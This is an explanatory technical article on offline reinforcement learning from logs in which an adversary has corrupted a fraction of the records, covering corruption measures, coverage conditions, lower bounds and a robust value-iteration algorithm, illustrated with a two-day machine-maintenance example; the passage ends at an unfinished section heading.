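# Offline reinforcement learning from partly corrupted data: guarantees and deep methods

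## Learning from logged data, and what it means for a fraction to be corrupted

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, such as a robot controller or a program that recommends treatments, observes the state of a system, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and then observes the system's new state. Its aim is to learn a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time. In the classical setting, the agent learns by trying actions and seeing what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn a good rule from a fixed log of past interactions, without testing any actions.

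Offline learning is most appealing where trial and error is too dangerous. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, where doctors and drivers produce records every day and an exploring algorithm could kill people. But an offline learner depends entirely on its log, and logs contain errors. Sensors drift, clerks mistype, and some people plant false entries, such as the fake reviews that distort recommendation systems. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, the human ratings that developers use to train language models, where an annotator may give a harmful answer a high reward by mistake or on purpose. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier theory of learning from corrupted data in the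 offline case. The possible guarantees for a policy learned from such a log depend heavily on how one measures the corrupted part, and the papers do not all measure it the same way.

### A machine that is good or worn

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

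Suppose a workshop has one machine and plans two days ahead, so H = 2. Each morning the machine is either good or worn, and the operator either runs it or services it. Profits are in arbitrary units. The last column shows how often each case occurs in a log of 500 past two-day episodes, or 1,000 records.

| State and action | Average profit | State next morning | Q on day 2 | Q on day 1 | Records in the log |
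|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, run | 0.5 | good or worn, half each | 0.5 | 0.85 | 550 |
| good, service | 0.1 | good | 0.1 | 0.6 | 80 |
| worn, run | 0.2 | worn | 0.2 | 0.4 | 350 |
| worn, service | 0.1 | good | 0.1 | 0.6 | 20 |

A policy π is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state and step. Its value function V gives the expected sum of rewards from a given step onward when the system starts in state s and the operator follows π. The Q-function gives the same sum for the case where the operator first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. For the best possible policy the two satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

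$$V^*_h(s)=\max_a Q^*_h(s,a),\qquad Q^*_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)+V^*_{h+1}(s')\big].$$

Value iteration solves this problem backwards from the last day. No day follows day 2, so Q equals the immediate profit, and running the machine is the better action in both states. A good machine is then worth 0.5 and a worn one 0.2. On day 1, Q also includes the expected value of day 2. Running a good machine yields 0.5 and leaves it good or worn with equal probability, so Q is 0.5 + (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.85. Running a worn machine gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, while servicing it gives 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The best policy therefore services a worn machine on day 1, although running it would earn more that day. The right side of the equation takes a function of the next state, adds today's reward, and averages over where the system may land. This operation is the Bellman operator, and two of the three common measures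 of corruption compare a clean Bellman operator with a corrupted one.

Theorists measure a learned policy by its suboptimality, the expected return of a comparison policy minus that of the learned policy, both in the clean environment. If four in five machines are good at the start of the first day, the best policy earns 0.80 on average and a policy that always runs the machine earns 0.76, so always running has a suboptimality of 0.04. Zhang and colleagues allow any comparison policy, not only the optimal one, which is useful when the log contains little information about the optimal policy.

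Yang and colleagues, like most researchers who develop deep methods, use an infinite-horizon MDP, in which a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, discounted rewards of at most 1 per step can add up to 100. This scale comes up again in counting corruption.

### Why rarely seen actions look too good

The learner has a dataset of N transitions, each a record (s, a, r, s′), instead of the first five columns of the table. The data-collecting distribution ν is the share of records that each state-action pair gets in the long run. In the workshop, ν is 0.55 for running a good machine and only 0.02 for servicing a worn one.

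Suppose the recorded profits have a standard deviation of 0.2 around their averages. The mean of 350 records is then typically off by about 0.01, the mean of 20 records by about 0.045, and a single record by 0.2, which is twice the true profit of a service. These errors go in both directions, but value iteration picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose two actions are equally good, and one has an exact estimate while the other's estimate has a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.2. The larger estimate then exceeds the true value by about 0.08 on average. Backward induction carries this excess into the values of all earlier steps, and the maximum taken at each of those steps adds more.

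An online agent would correct the mistake, because it would take the overrated action, receive a lower reward than expected and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't collect the new data it would need to do this. Neural networks make the problem worse because they also assign values to actions that never occur in the log, and taking the maximum over these values tends to select the most overestimated ones.

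The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting from each value estimate a penalty proportional to its uncertainty. The penalty is called a "bonus" because online learning adds the same quantity to make unexplored actions attractive. With a penalty of two standard errors, an estimate from 350 records is lowered by about 0.02 and an estimate from one record by 0.4. The resulting policy keeps to actions that are well represented in the log. This penalty is too small when records are corrupted, because twenty forged entries that agree with each other look like good evidence. The bonus for a corrupted log therefore has to account for the corrupted fraction ε as well as the sample size.

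### Coverage, in tables and in feature space

With four state-action pairs a table suffices. The joint angles of a robot form a continuum, and theory then needs some structure that lets a record about one situation inform the estimate for another. Most papers with proved bounds start from the linear MDP. It assumes a known feature map φ that turns each state-action pair into a vector of d numbers, with

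$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s'),\qquad R(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta+\omega.$$

The vector θ and the measures μ are unknown, and ω is noise with mean zero. Zhang and colleagues scale the problem so that φ has length at most 1 and expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the Bellman operator turns any function V of the next state into a function that is linear in φ, with weight vector θ + ∫V(s′)μ(s′)ds′, so each backward step of value iteration becomes a linear regression with d unknown weights. In the tabular special case, every state-action pair has its own coordinate. For the workshop, d = 4, φ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and θ is the profit column (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1).

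Two conditions describe how well the log covers such a problem. The stronger is uniform coverage. Write Σ_ν for the average of φφᵀ over the data-collecting distribution; the data satisfy uniform coverage at level ξ if

$$\Sigma_\nu=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^\top\big]\succeq \xi I,\qquad \xi>0,$$

that is, if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_ν is at least ξ. In words, every direction of feature space turns up in the data with at least that weight. For a table the eigenvalues are simply the shares of the cells, so the workshop has ξ = 0.02. No dataset can do better than 1/d, because the d eigenvalues add up to at most 1, and for the workshop that ceiling is 0.25.

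Real logs rarely cover everything. The weaker condition asks only that they cover what one comparison policy does. Let Σ̃ be the same average taken over the state-action pairs that the comparison policy visits. The relative condition number is

$$\kappa=\sup_{w}\frac{w^\top\tilde\Sigma\,w}{w^\top\Sigma_\nu\,w},$$

and partial coverage means that κ is finite. For a table κ is the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy visits a cell and how often the data do. The optimal workshop policy spends a tenth of its days servicing a worn machine, the log only a fiftieth, so κ = 5. For the policy that always runs the machine κ is about 1.1. Now delete the 20 service records. Then ξ drops to 0 and κ for the optimal policy becomes infinite, but κ for always running stays near 1.1. A learner can still hope to match a return of 0.76, just not 0.80. Zhang and colleagues make the same point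 in general terms: with enough clean data a pessimistic method eventually finds the best among the policies the data cover. Uniform coverage at level ξ implies κ ≤ 1/ξ for every policy, here 50, so the first condition contains the second.

Other papers use variants of these two. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace linear functions with an arbitrary function class. They require any two functions in the class that differ somewhere to also differ noticeably on the data, with a constant C in the role of ξ. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study problems with more features than records in which only s features matter, and need κ to be finite only along directions with at most 2s non-zero entries. Yang and colleagues assume that a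 ratio like the tabular κ is bounded on both the clean and the corrupted data. The second assumption is unusual because the adversary can influence whether it holds.

### The mean, the median and the local share of bad records

Robust statistics studied corrupted samples long before reinforcement learning did, and its basic lesson is that one false entry can ruin a mean but not a median. Suppose one cell of the workshop table holds 20 records of servicing a worn machine, each with a profit near 0.1, and a clerk types 100 in place of 0.1 in one of them. The mean jumps to about 5.1, and a learner that relies on it will always choose to service worn machines. The median stays near 0.1, and would do so even with nine false entries, because the middle of the sorted list stays within the range of the genuine entries as long as they are the majority.

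A corrupted record can shift the mean by any amount, because its effect is proportional to its distance from the mean, and that distance has no limit. Ordinary least squares, the regression behind standard value iteration, has the same weakness, since on a table it computes the mean of each cell. If rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, corrupting a tenth of the records could move a mean by at most 0.1. Zhang and colleagues allow unbounded rewards, so their algorithm uses a regression routine with a proved error bound under corruption.

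Even robust estimators can have error that more data does not remove. If the lowest tenth of a large normal sample is replaced with very high values, the median moves to what was the 60th percentile, a quarter of a standard deviation above the centre. With a hundred times more data and the same fraction replaced, the median moves just as far. More data averages out random noise but not a coordinated alteration, so bounds for corrupted data include a term in ε that remains as N goes to infinity.

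In reinforcement learning, corrupting a small fraction of the dataset can corrupt a large fraction of the records for one state-action pair. Two per cent of the workshop log is 20 records, which is exactly how many times a worn machine was serviced. An adversary who corrupts all 20 leaves no genuine data for that pair, so taking a median cannot help. Lower bounds that hold for every algorithm come from this kind of concentration.

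### Mixing in bad data, or replacing good data

The two standard models of corruption differ in how much the adversary gets to see. In Huber's mixture model, after the statistician Peter Huber (the Huber loss carries his name too, but is a different thing), every record comes independently from the distribution

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q,$$

where P is the clean distribution and Q is anything. The bad records may be as nasty as one likes, but whoever chose Q chose it in advance. The genuine records remain an honest random sample from P.

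Most papers on corrupted offline data assume strong contamination instead. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the experimenter first collects N clean transitions. The adversary then inspects all of them, replaces any εN with arbitrary transitions, and gives the resulting dataset to the learner. The replacements can differ from the originals by any amount, and the log does not mark which transitions were replaced.

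The two adversaries do different damage in the workshop example when ε = 0.02. A Huber adversary who puts all of Q on forged services of a worn machine produces about 20 forgeries among 1,000 draws. The remaining draws include 19 or 20 genuine services, so about half of the cell is still genuine. The strong adversary can replace all 20 genuine services with forgeries. The strong adversary can also do subtler damage by choosing which records to replace. Of the 550 records of running a good machine, about 275 end with the machine still good. If the adversary swaps 20 of those for records that end with a worn machine, the estimated chance of staying good falls from 0.50 to 0.46, and no single record looks odd.

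Zhang and colleagues attach Huber's name to the general practice of letting an adversary corrupt a small fraction of the data arbitrarily, but their own assumption is stronger than Huber's mixture. An algorithm that withstands the strong adversary also withstands the mixture, apart from a small allowance for the mixture's random number of bad records, while one that withstands the mixture may not withstand the strong adversary.

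### Three totals that do not convert

Zhang and colleagues define ε as the fraction of transitions that differ in any way from the clean ones, so a reward that is off by 0.001 counts the same as one that is off by 1,000.

Ye and colleagues add up how much the alterations matter. Their adversary acts during collection: at each step, after the collector has chosen an action, the adversary alters the reward and the next state before the collector sees them. The collector then reacts to the false state, and the rest of the episode takes another course. Comparing records one by one makes little sense in that case, since it is hard to tell whether a later record differs because of a new alteration or an old one. So they compare operators. Each step h of each episode i gets its own corrupted Bellman operator, written with a subscript i, and the gap at that step is

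$$\zeta_i^h=\big(\mathcal{T}^h g^{h+1}-\mathcal{T}_i^h g^{h+1}\big)(s_i^h,a_i^h),$$

where g is a function that assigns each next state a value between 0 and 1. The cumulative corruption ζ bounds the sum of the absolute gaps over all n episodes and H steps. Rewards are non-negative and an episode's total reward is at most 1, which the workshop's average profits just satisfy (0.5 + 0.5). State and action stay as the collector experienced them.

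Yang and colleagues allow alterations of all four parts of a record and need a second term for that:

$$\zeta=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(2\zeta_i+\log\zeta_i'\big).$$

Here ζ_i is again a gap between the clean and corrupted Bellman operators, this time the largest gap over all value functions between 0 and R_max/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. The new quantity ζ′_i is the largest factor by which the probability of any action in state s_i differs between the corrupted data and the policy that collected the clean data. The logarithm appears because the proof measures the distance between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of log-ratios of probabilities. When no states or actions are altered, Yang and colleagues set the factor to 1, so its logarithm is 0. Strictly, this holds only for a very large dataset, because in a finite one the observed frequencies vary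 slightly by chance even without corruption.

Four alterations of the workshop log show how much the totals differ. The figures follow from the definitions, assuming that value functions lie between 0 and 1 in both ζ columns, to keep them comparable, and that the clean frequencies match the collecting policy exactly.

| Alteration | Fraction ε (Zhang and colleagues) | ζ (Ye and colleagues) | ζ (Yang and colleagues) |
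|---|---|---|---|
| 20 first-day services of a good machine now end in "worn" | 0.02 | 20 | 40 |
| Every reward is 0.001 too high | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One reward reads 1,000 | 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 10 services of a worn machine now read "run" | 0.01 | not defined | more than 250 |

Ye and colleagues convert between the first two measures with ε = ζ/(nH), which matches the first row, where 20/(500 × 2) = 0.02. But that row uses the worst possible g, which gives a good machine the value 1 and a worn machine the value 0. With the true day-2 values, 0.5 and 0.2, each altered record adds 0.3, so ζ is 6 and the formula gives ε = 0.006. The same forgery on the second day would add nothing to ζ, because no value is left to lose after the last step, yet the fraction would still be 0.02. The formula is therefore an equality only when every altered record shifts its target by the full range.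 If clean and corrupted targets both stay between 0 and 1, the inequality ζ ≤ εnH still holds.

The two measures disagree sharply in the second and third rows. A miscalibrated meter that adds 0.001 to every reward corrupts the entire log, so every bound in ε becomes vacuous, even though ζ is only 1. A single absurd entry has the opposite effect. It corrupts only a thousandth of the data, which a method with robust regression can tolerate, but it makes ζ as large as the number of entries in the log, so a bound in ζ becomes vacuous. Which measure suits a given log depends on whether its errors are few and large or many and small.

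The fourth row is the strangest because altering a few records produces a much larger corruption total. The log contains 370 records in the worn state, 20 of them services. Relabeling ten services as runs halves the frequency of servicing in that state, so ζ′ is at least 2 there. Under the definition, this applies to every record in the worn state, altered or not, so their logarithms sum to at least 370 × log 2, or about 256. Relabeling all twenty makes the ratio infinite. Yang and colleagues describe the dependence on altered states and actions as only logarithmic, which is right for each record but not for the sum over a state that many records share.

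Their own conversion, ζ ≤ εN, which they offer to compare their bound with that of Zhang and colleagues, has this problem and also one of scale. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, value functions reach up to 100, so a single altered next state can contribute 2 × 100 = 200 to ζ. Twenty such records can contribute 4,000, whereas the conversion allows at most 20. The inequality holds if one rescales values so that each record contributes at most 1 and leaves states and actions unchanged, but the constants of the bound must then account for the rescaling.

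If 2% of all records are bad by a fixed amount, ζ grows in proportion to the log. Ye and colleagues prove that the effect of corruption vanishes in the long run when ζ grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and Yang and colleagues have a similar condition in terms of N. These results cover an ever longer log with a fixed number of bad days, but not one in which 2% of every year's records are false.

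Tran and colleagues use yet another unit, the whole trajectory. Their adversary may corrupt up to εN trajectories, where N is the number of episodes. Each trajectory has H records, so 2% of trajectories is also 2% of records, which in the workshop means ten episodes or 20 records. But 20 bad records scattered over 20 different episodes corrupt 4% of the trajectories, and with episodes of 1,000 steps, one bad record in a thousand can corrupt them all. A guarantee for corrupted trajectories at level ε therefore covers scattered records only up to a level of ε/H.

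### What gets altered, and how the benchmarks keep score

Each type of corruption alters one entry in a record (s, a, r, s′). Observation corruption alters the state s, action corruption the action a, reward corruption the reward r, and dynamics corruption the next state s′. A state normally appears twice in a log, as the next state of one record and as the state of the following one. Yang and colleagues corrupt the two copies independently. Someone reading the log in order could notice the mismatch, but the algorithms can't, because they train on single records in random order.

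Experiments set the amount of corruption through the share of records altered (the corruption rate) and the size of each alteration (the corruption scale). In their experiments, Ye and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both write c for the rate and ε for the scale, which can confuse readers of Zhang and colleagues, who use ε for the corrupted fraction. Ye and colleagues calculate the total corruption used in the theory by multiplying the number of altered records by the scale. They concede that this may not hold for rewards, and it fails for their adversarial reward attack, which replaces a reward with its negative multiplied by the scale. At scale 1, the attack changes a reward by twice its original size, which can differ from record to record.

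Random corruption adds noise to the chosen entries, except rewards, which it replaces with random numbers. Adversarial corruption flips the sign of rewards. For states, actions and next states, it first trains value functions on clean data, then moves the chosen entry, within a fixed box, to where those functions give the lowest value. Even adversarial corruption is weaker than strong contamination, because the attacked records are a random sample. The attacker therefore cannot concentrate the whole budget on a cell that the log barely covers.

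The datasets come from D4RL, a public benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. The papers on corruption mostly use three of its simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d and Halfcheetah, which earn reward for moving forward. The "medium-replay" datasets contain what an online agent did in the course of its training, and the "medium-expert" datasets mix equal parts of mediocre and expert behaviour. Results usually appear as a normalized score,

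$$100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{return of a random policy}}{\text{return of an expert policy}-\text{return of a random policy}},$$

so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Scores can leave that range at both ends. In the results of Yang and colleagues on medium-expert data they run from about −5 to above 113. Ye and colleagues report raw returns, in the thousands for a running Halfcheetah, and a reader cannot set the two papers side by side without first converting one of them.

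All these experiments run the trained policy in the unaltered simulator, so they do not test robustness to an environment that changes or is attacked at test time.

The normalized score compares a learned policy with a fixed expert, while the suboptimality in the theorems compares it with a policy that the data cover. A medium-replay dataset may contain nothing close to the expert, so a score of 60 after corruption can mean a large loss or almost none. Yang and colleagues also report the percentage by which each method falls short of its own score on clean data. This isolates the effect of the corruption but favors methods whose clean scores were already low.

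## Limits that no algorithm can beat

Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound for linear MDPs with d features and horizon H, where an adversary may replace a fraction ε of the records in the log. For every algorithm, there is a problem on which it loses Ω(dHε), meaning at least a fixed constant times dHε, however long the log. The proof needs only the tabular case, in which d = SA, the number of states times the number of actions.

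### One pair takes the whole attack

Suppose there are 50 state-action pairs, 100,000 records and ε = 0.005, so the adversary may alter 500 records. The pairs average 2,000 records each, so at least one has 2,000 or fewer. If it has 2,000 and the adversary makes all 500 alterations there, a quarter of its records are false. When rewards are 0 or 1, that can shift the pair's mean reward by 0.25. In general, the adversary can shift the mean reward of a pair with a 1/(SA) share of the records by ε divided by that share, which is SAε, or dε.

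The shift is harmful because the learner cannot detect it. We call the least-sampled pair the target and some other pair the rival, and consider two worlds with the same transitions.

| | Target's true mean reward | Rival's true mean reward | Target's mean in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, clean log | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| World B, 500 rewards altered | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

Every other pair gives a reward of 0 in both worlds. In world B, about 500 of the target's 2,000 records show a reward of 1, and the adversary changes them all to 0. The learner then has the same log in both worlds, so it must choose the same way in both. It loses 0.125 per step in world B if it prefers the rival, and the same amount in world A if it prefers the target. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss loses 0.0625 per step on average in each world, and any other mixture loses more in one of them.

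The factor H comes from repeating the mistake. Zhang and colleagues arrange the states as a tree, and the agent starts at the root. Half of the actions in each inner state lead to a child, and all other actions, including every action in a leaf, leave the state unchanged. With five states and ten actions per state, the agent can reach any of the four leaves in one step. If the target and the rival are both leaf actions and H = 20, the agent can repeat its choice for the remaining 19 steps. Choosing by coin toss then loses about 1.2 in total, which is a quarter of the best possible return in world B and half of it in world A.

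The proof has a small gap here because the least-sampled pair might move the agent to another state, and the agent can make that move only once. Restricting the search to pairs that leave the state unchanged closes the gap. At least half of all pairs leave the state unchanged, so one of them has a share of at most 2/(SA), and the bound loses only a factor of 2.

The number of ones among the target's records varies by chance. When the expected number equals the budget of 500, the adversary can erase them all in only about half of the logs. The proof allows another factor of one half for variation in how often the target appears, and concludes that the two logs coincide with probability at least 1/4. Zhang and colleagues state the stronger claim that no algorithm finds a better policy with probability above 1/4 on all MDPs, but the proof supports only a constant chance of failure, at least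 1/8 in one of the two worlds. That chance is higher if the target's reward in world B is 1 with probability 20% instead of 25%, and the rival's with probability 10%. The target's records then contain about 400 ones, give or take 20, so a budget of 500 almost always suffices, and the chance of failure in one of the worlds comes close to 1/2.

### Why the number of pairs matters

A longer log does not help, because the adversary's budget grows in proportion. The bound also holds for every data-collecting distribution, even one that the learner designs in advance without knowing the MDP, so choosing the data well does not help either. The best such design samples all pairs equally often, as in the example. More pairs make the problem worse: with 200, the least-sampled pair has at most 500 records, and the adversary can falsify them all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible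 in the worst case once d reaches 1/ε.

Robust mean estimation has no such penalty. Suppose each of the 100,000 records were a vector of 50 measurements, and the task were to estimate the 50 means. Each record would inform all 50 estimates, so 500 false records would corrupt 0.5% of the entries for each mean. Statisticians have estimators for this problem whose error does not grow with the number of measurements. In tabular reinforcement learning, each record informs the estimate for only one state-action pair. The learner must estimate 50 separate means from 2,000 records each, and the adversary can use all 500 false records against one of them. Zhang and colleagues call this a multi-task effect.

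The adversary in this construction alters only rewards. Every false reward is 0, an ordinary value, so neither robust regression nor a cap on rewards removes it. The adversary does not need to see the data first, because knowing the data-collecting distribution is enough to identify the rarest pair.

Much the same attack works under Huber's mixture model, in which forged records join the log but the adversary can't choose which genuine ones are removed. The target then has about 1,990 genuine records and 500 forged ones. If its true reward is always 0 and every forgery shows 1, the log contains 500 rewards of 1. If its true reward is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and every forgery shows 0, the log contains about 498. Sampling noise hides the difference, so true means of 0 and 0.25 again look alike.

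### One log, two bandits

This argument holds even if the learner knows ε. Zhang and colleagues also proved that, without good coverage, no algorithm that does not know ε can do well on both clean and corrupted data. Their example is a two-armed bandit, a decision problem with one state, one step and two actions (arms).

Suppose the log has 1,000 records. Arm 1 appears in 100 of them, always with a reward of 1. Arm 2 appears in the other 900, and half of those show a reward of 1. Write p for the share of arm 1, so p = 0.1, and let ε be 0.1 as well. Two worlds fit this log:

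- In the clean world, arm 1 always pays 1 and arm 2 pays 0.5 on average.
- In the corrupted world, arm 1 always pays 0 and arm 2 pays 0.5 on average. The adversary has spent the whole budget of 100 alterations on changing arm 1's rewards from 0 to 1.

In the clean world, arm 1 is the best choice and the log covers it, with a relative condition number κ of 1/p = 10. Any algorithm whose loss against every covered policy vanishes as a clean log grows must therefore choose arm 1 when it gets this log. In the corrupted world, arm 1 earns 0, which is 0.5 less than arm 2, and the log covers arm 2 very well (κ = 1/0.9, about 1.1). An algorithm that prefers arm 2 avoids this loss but loses 0.5 in the clean world, however much more clean data of the same kind it gets. Choosing an arm by coin toss loses 0.25 in both worlds.

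In the general version, arm 1 supplies a fraction p of the records, for any p between ε and 1/2. Its mean reward is 1/2 + ε/(2p) in the clean world and 1/2 − ε/(2p) in the corrupted one. The adversary must shift this mean by ε/p to make the two worlds look the same, and the wrong choice loses ε/(2p). With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.1. With p = ε, it is 0.5 however small ε is, so the worst-case loss from not knowing ε does not shrink as corruption becomes rarer. For example, if the adversary can alter one record in ten thousand, the loss is 0.5 in a log of a million records with 100 from arm 1.

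### What knowing ε buys

If a learner can assume that the log is clean, it correctly chooses arm 1. If it can assume only that the adversary altered at most 100 rewards, it can compute a lower bound on each arm's true mean. All 100 of arm 1's rewards could have been altered, so its mean could be 0. Arm 2 has 450 ones in 900 records, and at most 100 of them could have been altered, so its mean is at least 350/900, or about 0.39. A pessimistic learner chooses arm 2 because its lower bound is higher.

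This is the right choice in the corrupted world but loses 0.5 in the clean one. A learner that knows an upper limit on corruption still cannot tell which world produced the log, but it can stop competing with a policy that a tenth of the data support and keep a guarantee against one that nine tenths support. The pessimistic algorithm of Zhang and colleagues uses ε in the same way, to set the size of its bonus.

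A wrong value of ε can undo the benefit. Suppose the learner assumes that at most 5% of the rewards are false when the real figure is 10%. Under that assumption, at least 50 of arm 1's 100 rewards are genuine, so arm 1 has a floor of 0.5, while arm 2 has a floor of 400/900, or about 0.44. The learner chooses arm 1 and, in the corrupted world, receives no reward. It would choose arm 2 if it assumed a level above about 5.6%. Overstating ε can also lead to the wrong choice, since a learner that assumes 6% when the log is clean passes up the better arm. The true ε cannot be determined from the log, so whoever sets the value needs other evidence, such as a check of sampled records against their originals.

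### Online learners can try the arm again

An online learner can gather more evidence by choosing which arm to try. If it pulls each arm 500 times and the adversary can still corrupt 100 of the 1,000 results, the adversary can shift arm 1's observed mean by at most 100/500 = 0.2. That mean is then at least 0.8 in the clean world and at most 0.2 in the corrupted one. Arm 2's mean is 0.5, so the learner chooses correctly without knowing ε. The offline construction works only because the log contains so few pulls of arm 1.

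In a larger MDP, trying everything equally often is harder because the learner first has to reach each state. Zhang and colleagues point to their earlier work on natural policy gradient, an online method that comes within order √(κε) of the best return without knowing ε. It requires an exploration policy that already covers the relevant states. Without such a policy, the best online result they knew of, by Lykouris and colleagues, also works without knowing ε but tolerates only a corrupted fraction of order 1/√T over T episodes, or about one in a thousand for a million episodes.

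The dimension factor d may also be specific to offline learning. The best lower bound that Zhang and colleagues knew for online learning was Ω(Hε), without d. An online learner can stop sampling state-action pairs that look poor and spend its remaining trials on the most promising ones, which gives the adversary less room to concentrate its corruption. When they wrote, it was an open question whether any online algorithm achieves a loss of order Hε without extra information.

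### The same limit in cumulative corruption

Ye and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for cumulative corruption ζ. With n episodes, every algorithm has suboptimality of at least order ζ/(nC) on some linear MDP, where C is their coverage constant. In a linear MDP, C is at most of order 1/d, and the bound is Ω(dζ/n) for data that reach this level.

Their proof adapts the one by Zhang and colleagues, with the same two worlds, the same probability of 1/4 and most of the same assumptions: a linear MDP in tabular form, a fixed data-collecting distribution, and an adversary who can concentrate on the least-visited pair of a tree. They require the data to cover every direction, and the learner knows ζ, so the loss comes neither from poor coverage nor from ignorance of the corruption level. Their adversary acts while the data come in, but the timing makes no difference here because the collector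 picks actions uniformly at random and does not react to false rewards.

The two bounds agree once returns are put on the same scale. Ye and colleagues limit the total reward of an episode to 1, so each reward in their tree is either 0 or 1/H. If the earlier 100,000 records form 5,000 episodes of 20 steps, altering 500 rewards by 1/20 each gives ζ = 25. Then dζ/n is 50 × 25/5,000 = 0.25, where returns are at most 1. The other bound, dHε, is 50 × 20 × 0.005 = 5, where returns are at most 20, so both bounds equal a quarter of the maximum return.

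### What the bounds leave open

Zhang and colleagues call learning without ε impossible "without full coverage". The bandit log does cover both arms, at level ξ = 0.1, but that is too little because ξ is no larger than ε. If the adversary could alter only 10 of the 1,000 rewards, arm 1's mean would move by at most 0.1. A learner that picked the arm with the higher mean, without using ε, would then lose at most about 0.1 plus sampling error, and only the sampling error on clean data.

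Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this. Under uniform coverage, their algorithm needs neither ε nor ξ, provided that the regression routine inside it does not need ε. In the published version, they add that ordinary least squares is good enough when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues use ζ in their algorithm and leave the case of unknown ζ to future work.

Both lower bounds concern the hardest problem of a given size, and many problems are easier. In the example with 50 pairs, an adversary who alters only rewards can change the difference between two pairs by at most 0.25 if each has 2,000 records. If the best pair leads by clearly more than that, picking the pair with the highest mean still finds it. For the hardest problems, the true limit may be higher than dHε. Even with the best possible coverage, the upper bound that Zhang and colleagues prove for their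 own algorithm is larger than dHε by a factor of H².

Weaker adversaries may also allow better rates. The lower bound still holds for an adversary who has not seen the data, because it can target the rarest pair. The factor d disappears only if the adversary can't choose which pair to corrupt. If 500 alterations land at random among the 100,000 records, as they do in the benchmark attacks, about ten hit the target pair, and its mean moves by about 0.005 instead of 0.25.

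*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, 2024) makes a similar distinction for online learning, between strong corruption, whose size depends on the action the learner has chosen, and weak corruption, whose size does not. For linear bandits with random rewards, the paper fully characterizes the gap between the best achievable regret (total loss over the course of learning) in the two cases. Ye and colleagues also mention an online method by Wei and colleagues that handles an unknown amount of corruption when the adversary must act before the learner decides. Neither result carries over directly to a fixed log, where the learner makes no choices during data collection.

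Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the factor d is avoidable in easier tasks, such as estimating the return of a given policy or imitating the policy that produced the data. When estimating return, it is clearly avoidable for some policies. If the policy visits the target pair in a fiftieth of its steps, an error of 0.25 in that pair's mean reward changes the estimated reward per step by only 0.005.

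## Robust regression when the data cover every direction

Zhang and colleagues pair their lower bound with an algorithm, Robust Least-Squares Value Iteration (R-LSVI), which is value iteration with a regression routine that tolerates corrupted records. When the data cover all directions of feature space about equally, its loss has the same dependence on d and ε as the lower bound. The remaining gap is in the horizon H, and part of it comes from loose counting.

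### The algorithm on the workshop log

R-LSVI works in four steps:

1. Split the log at random into H parts of N/H records each, one part for each step of the episode.
2. Set the value after the last step to zero.
3. Go backwards from the last step. At step h, give each record in part h the target r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′), which is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the recorded next state. Regress these targets on the features φ(s, a) to get a weight vector ŵₕ.
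4. Set Q̂ₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀŵₕ, clipped to the range from 0 to H − h + 1, the most that the remaining steps can earn on average. The policy at step h takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, and V̂ₕ(s) is that highest value.

The general algorithm also subtracts a pessimism bonus in step 4. Under uniform coverage the bonus is zero.

In the workshop H = 2, so each part has 500 records, of which about 10 record the service of a worn machine. Suppose one of these ten in the day-2 part has the clerk's profit of 100 instead of 0.1. Least squares takes the mean of each cell, so it values servicing a worn machine on day 2 at about 10.1, whereas a median would be unaffected by the false entry. Clipping lowers the estimate from least squares to 1, which is still five times the value of running the machine. The error then spreads to day 1, because a worn machine now appears to be worth 1 the next day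 and a good one only 0.5. The estimate for running a worn machine on day 1 is therefore 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, compared with 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 for servicing it. The resulting policy runs a worn machine on day 1 and services it on day 2, the reverse of the best policy, and earns 0.70 on average instead of 0.80.

The split in step 1 ignores the day on which the operator made each record, because the machine behaves the same way on both days and any record can be used in either day's regression. If both regressions used the same records, V̂₂ would already contain their noise, and the errors in the day-1 targets would no longer average to zero. With separate parts, V̂ₕ₊₁ does not depend on the records in part h, so ordinary regression guarantees apply. The usual alternative is a covering argument, which proves the error bound for every value function that the algorithm could produce and increases the bound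 by a factor of √d. Splitting avoids this factor but leaves each regression with only N/H records. Zhang and colleagues split the data mainly for the proof and consider the split unnecessary in practice.

The separation holds only if the false records in one part do not depend on the genuine records in another. A strong adversary inspects the whole log before choosing the false records, so those in the day-2 part can depend on the noise in the day-1 part. A covering argument would repair the proof but raise the power of d in the term that shrinks with N.

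### Inside a regression oracle

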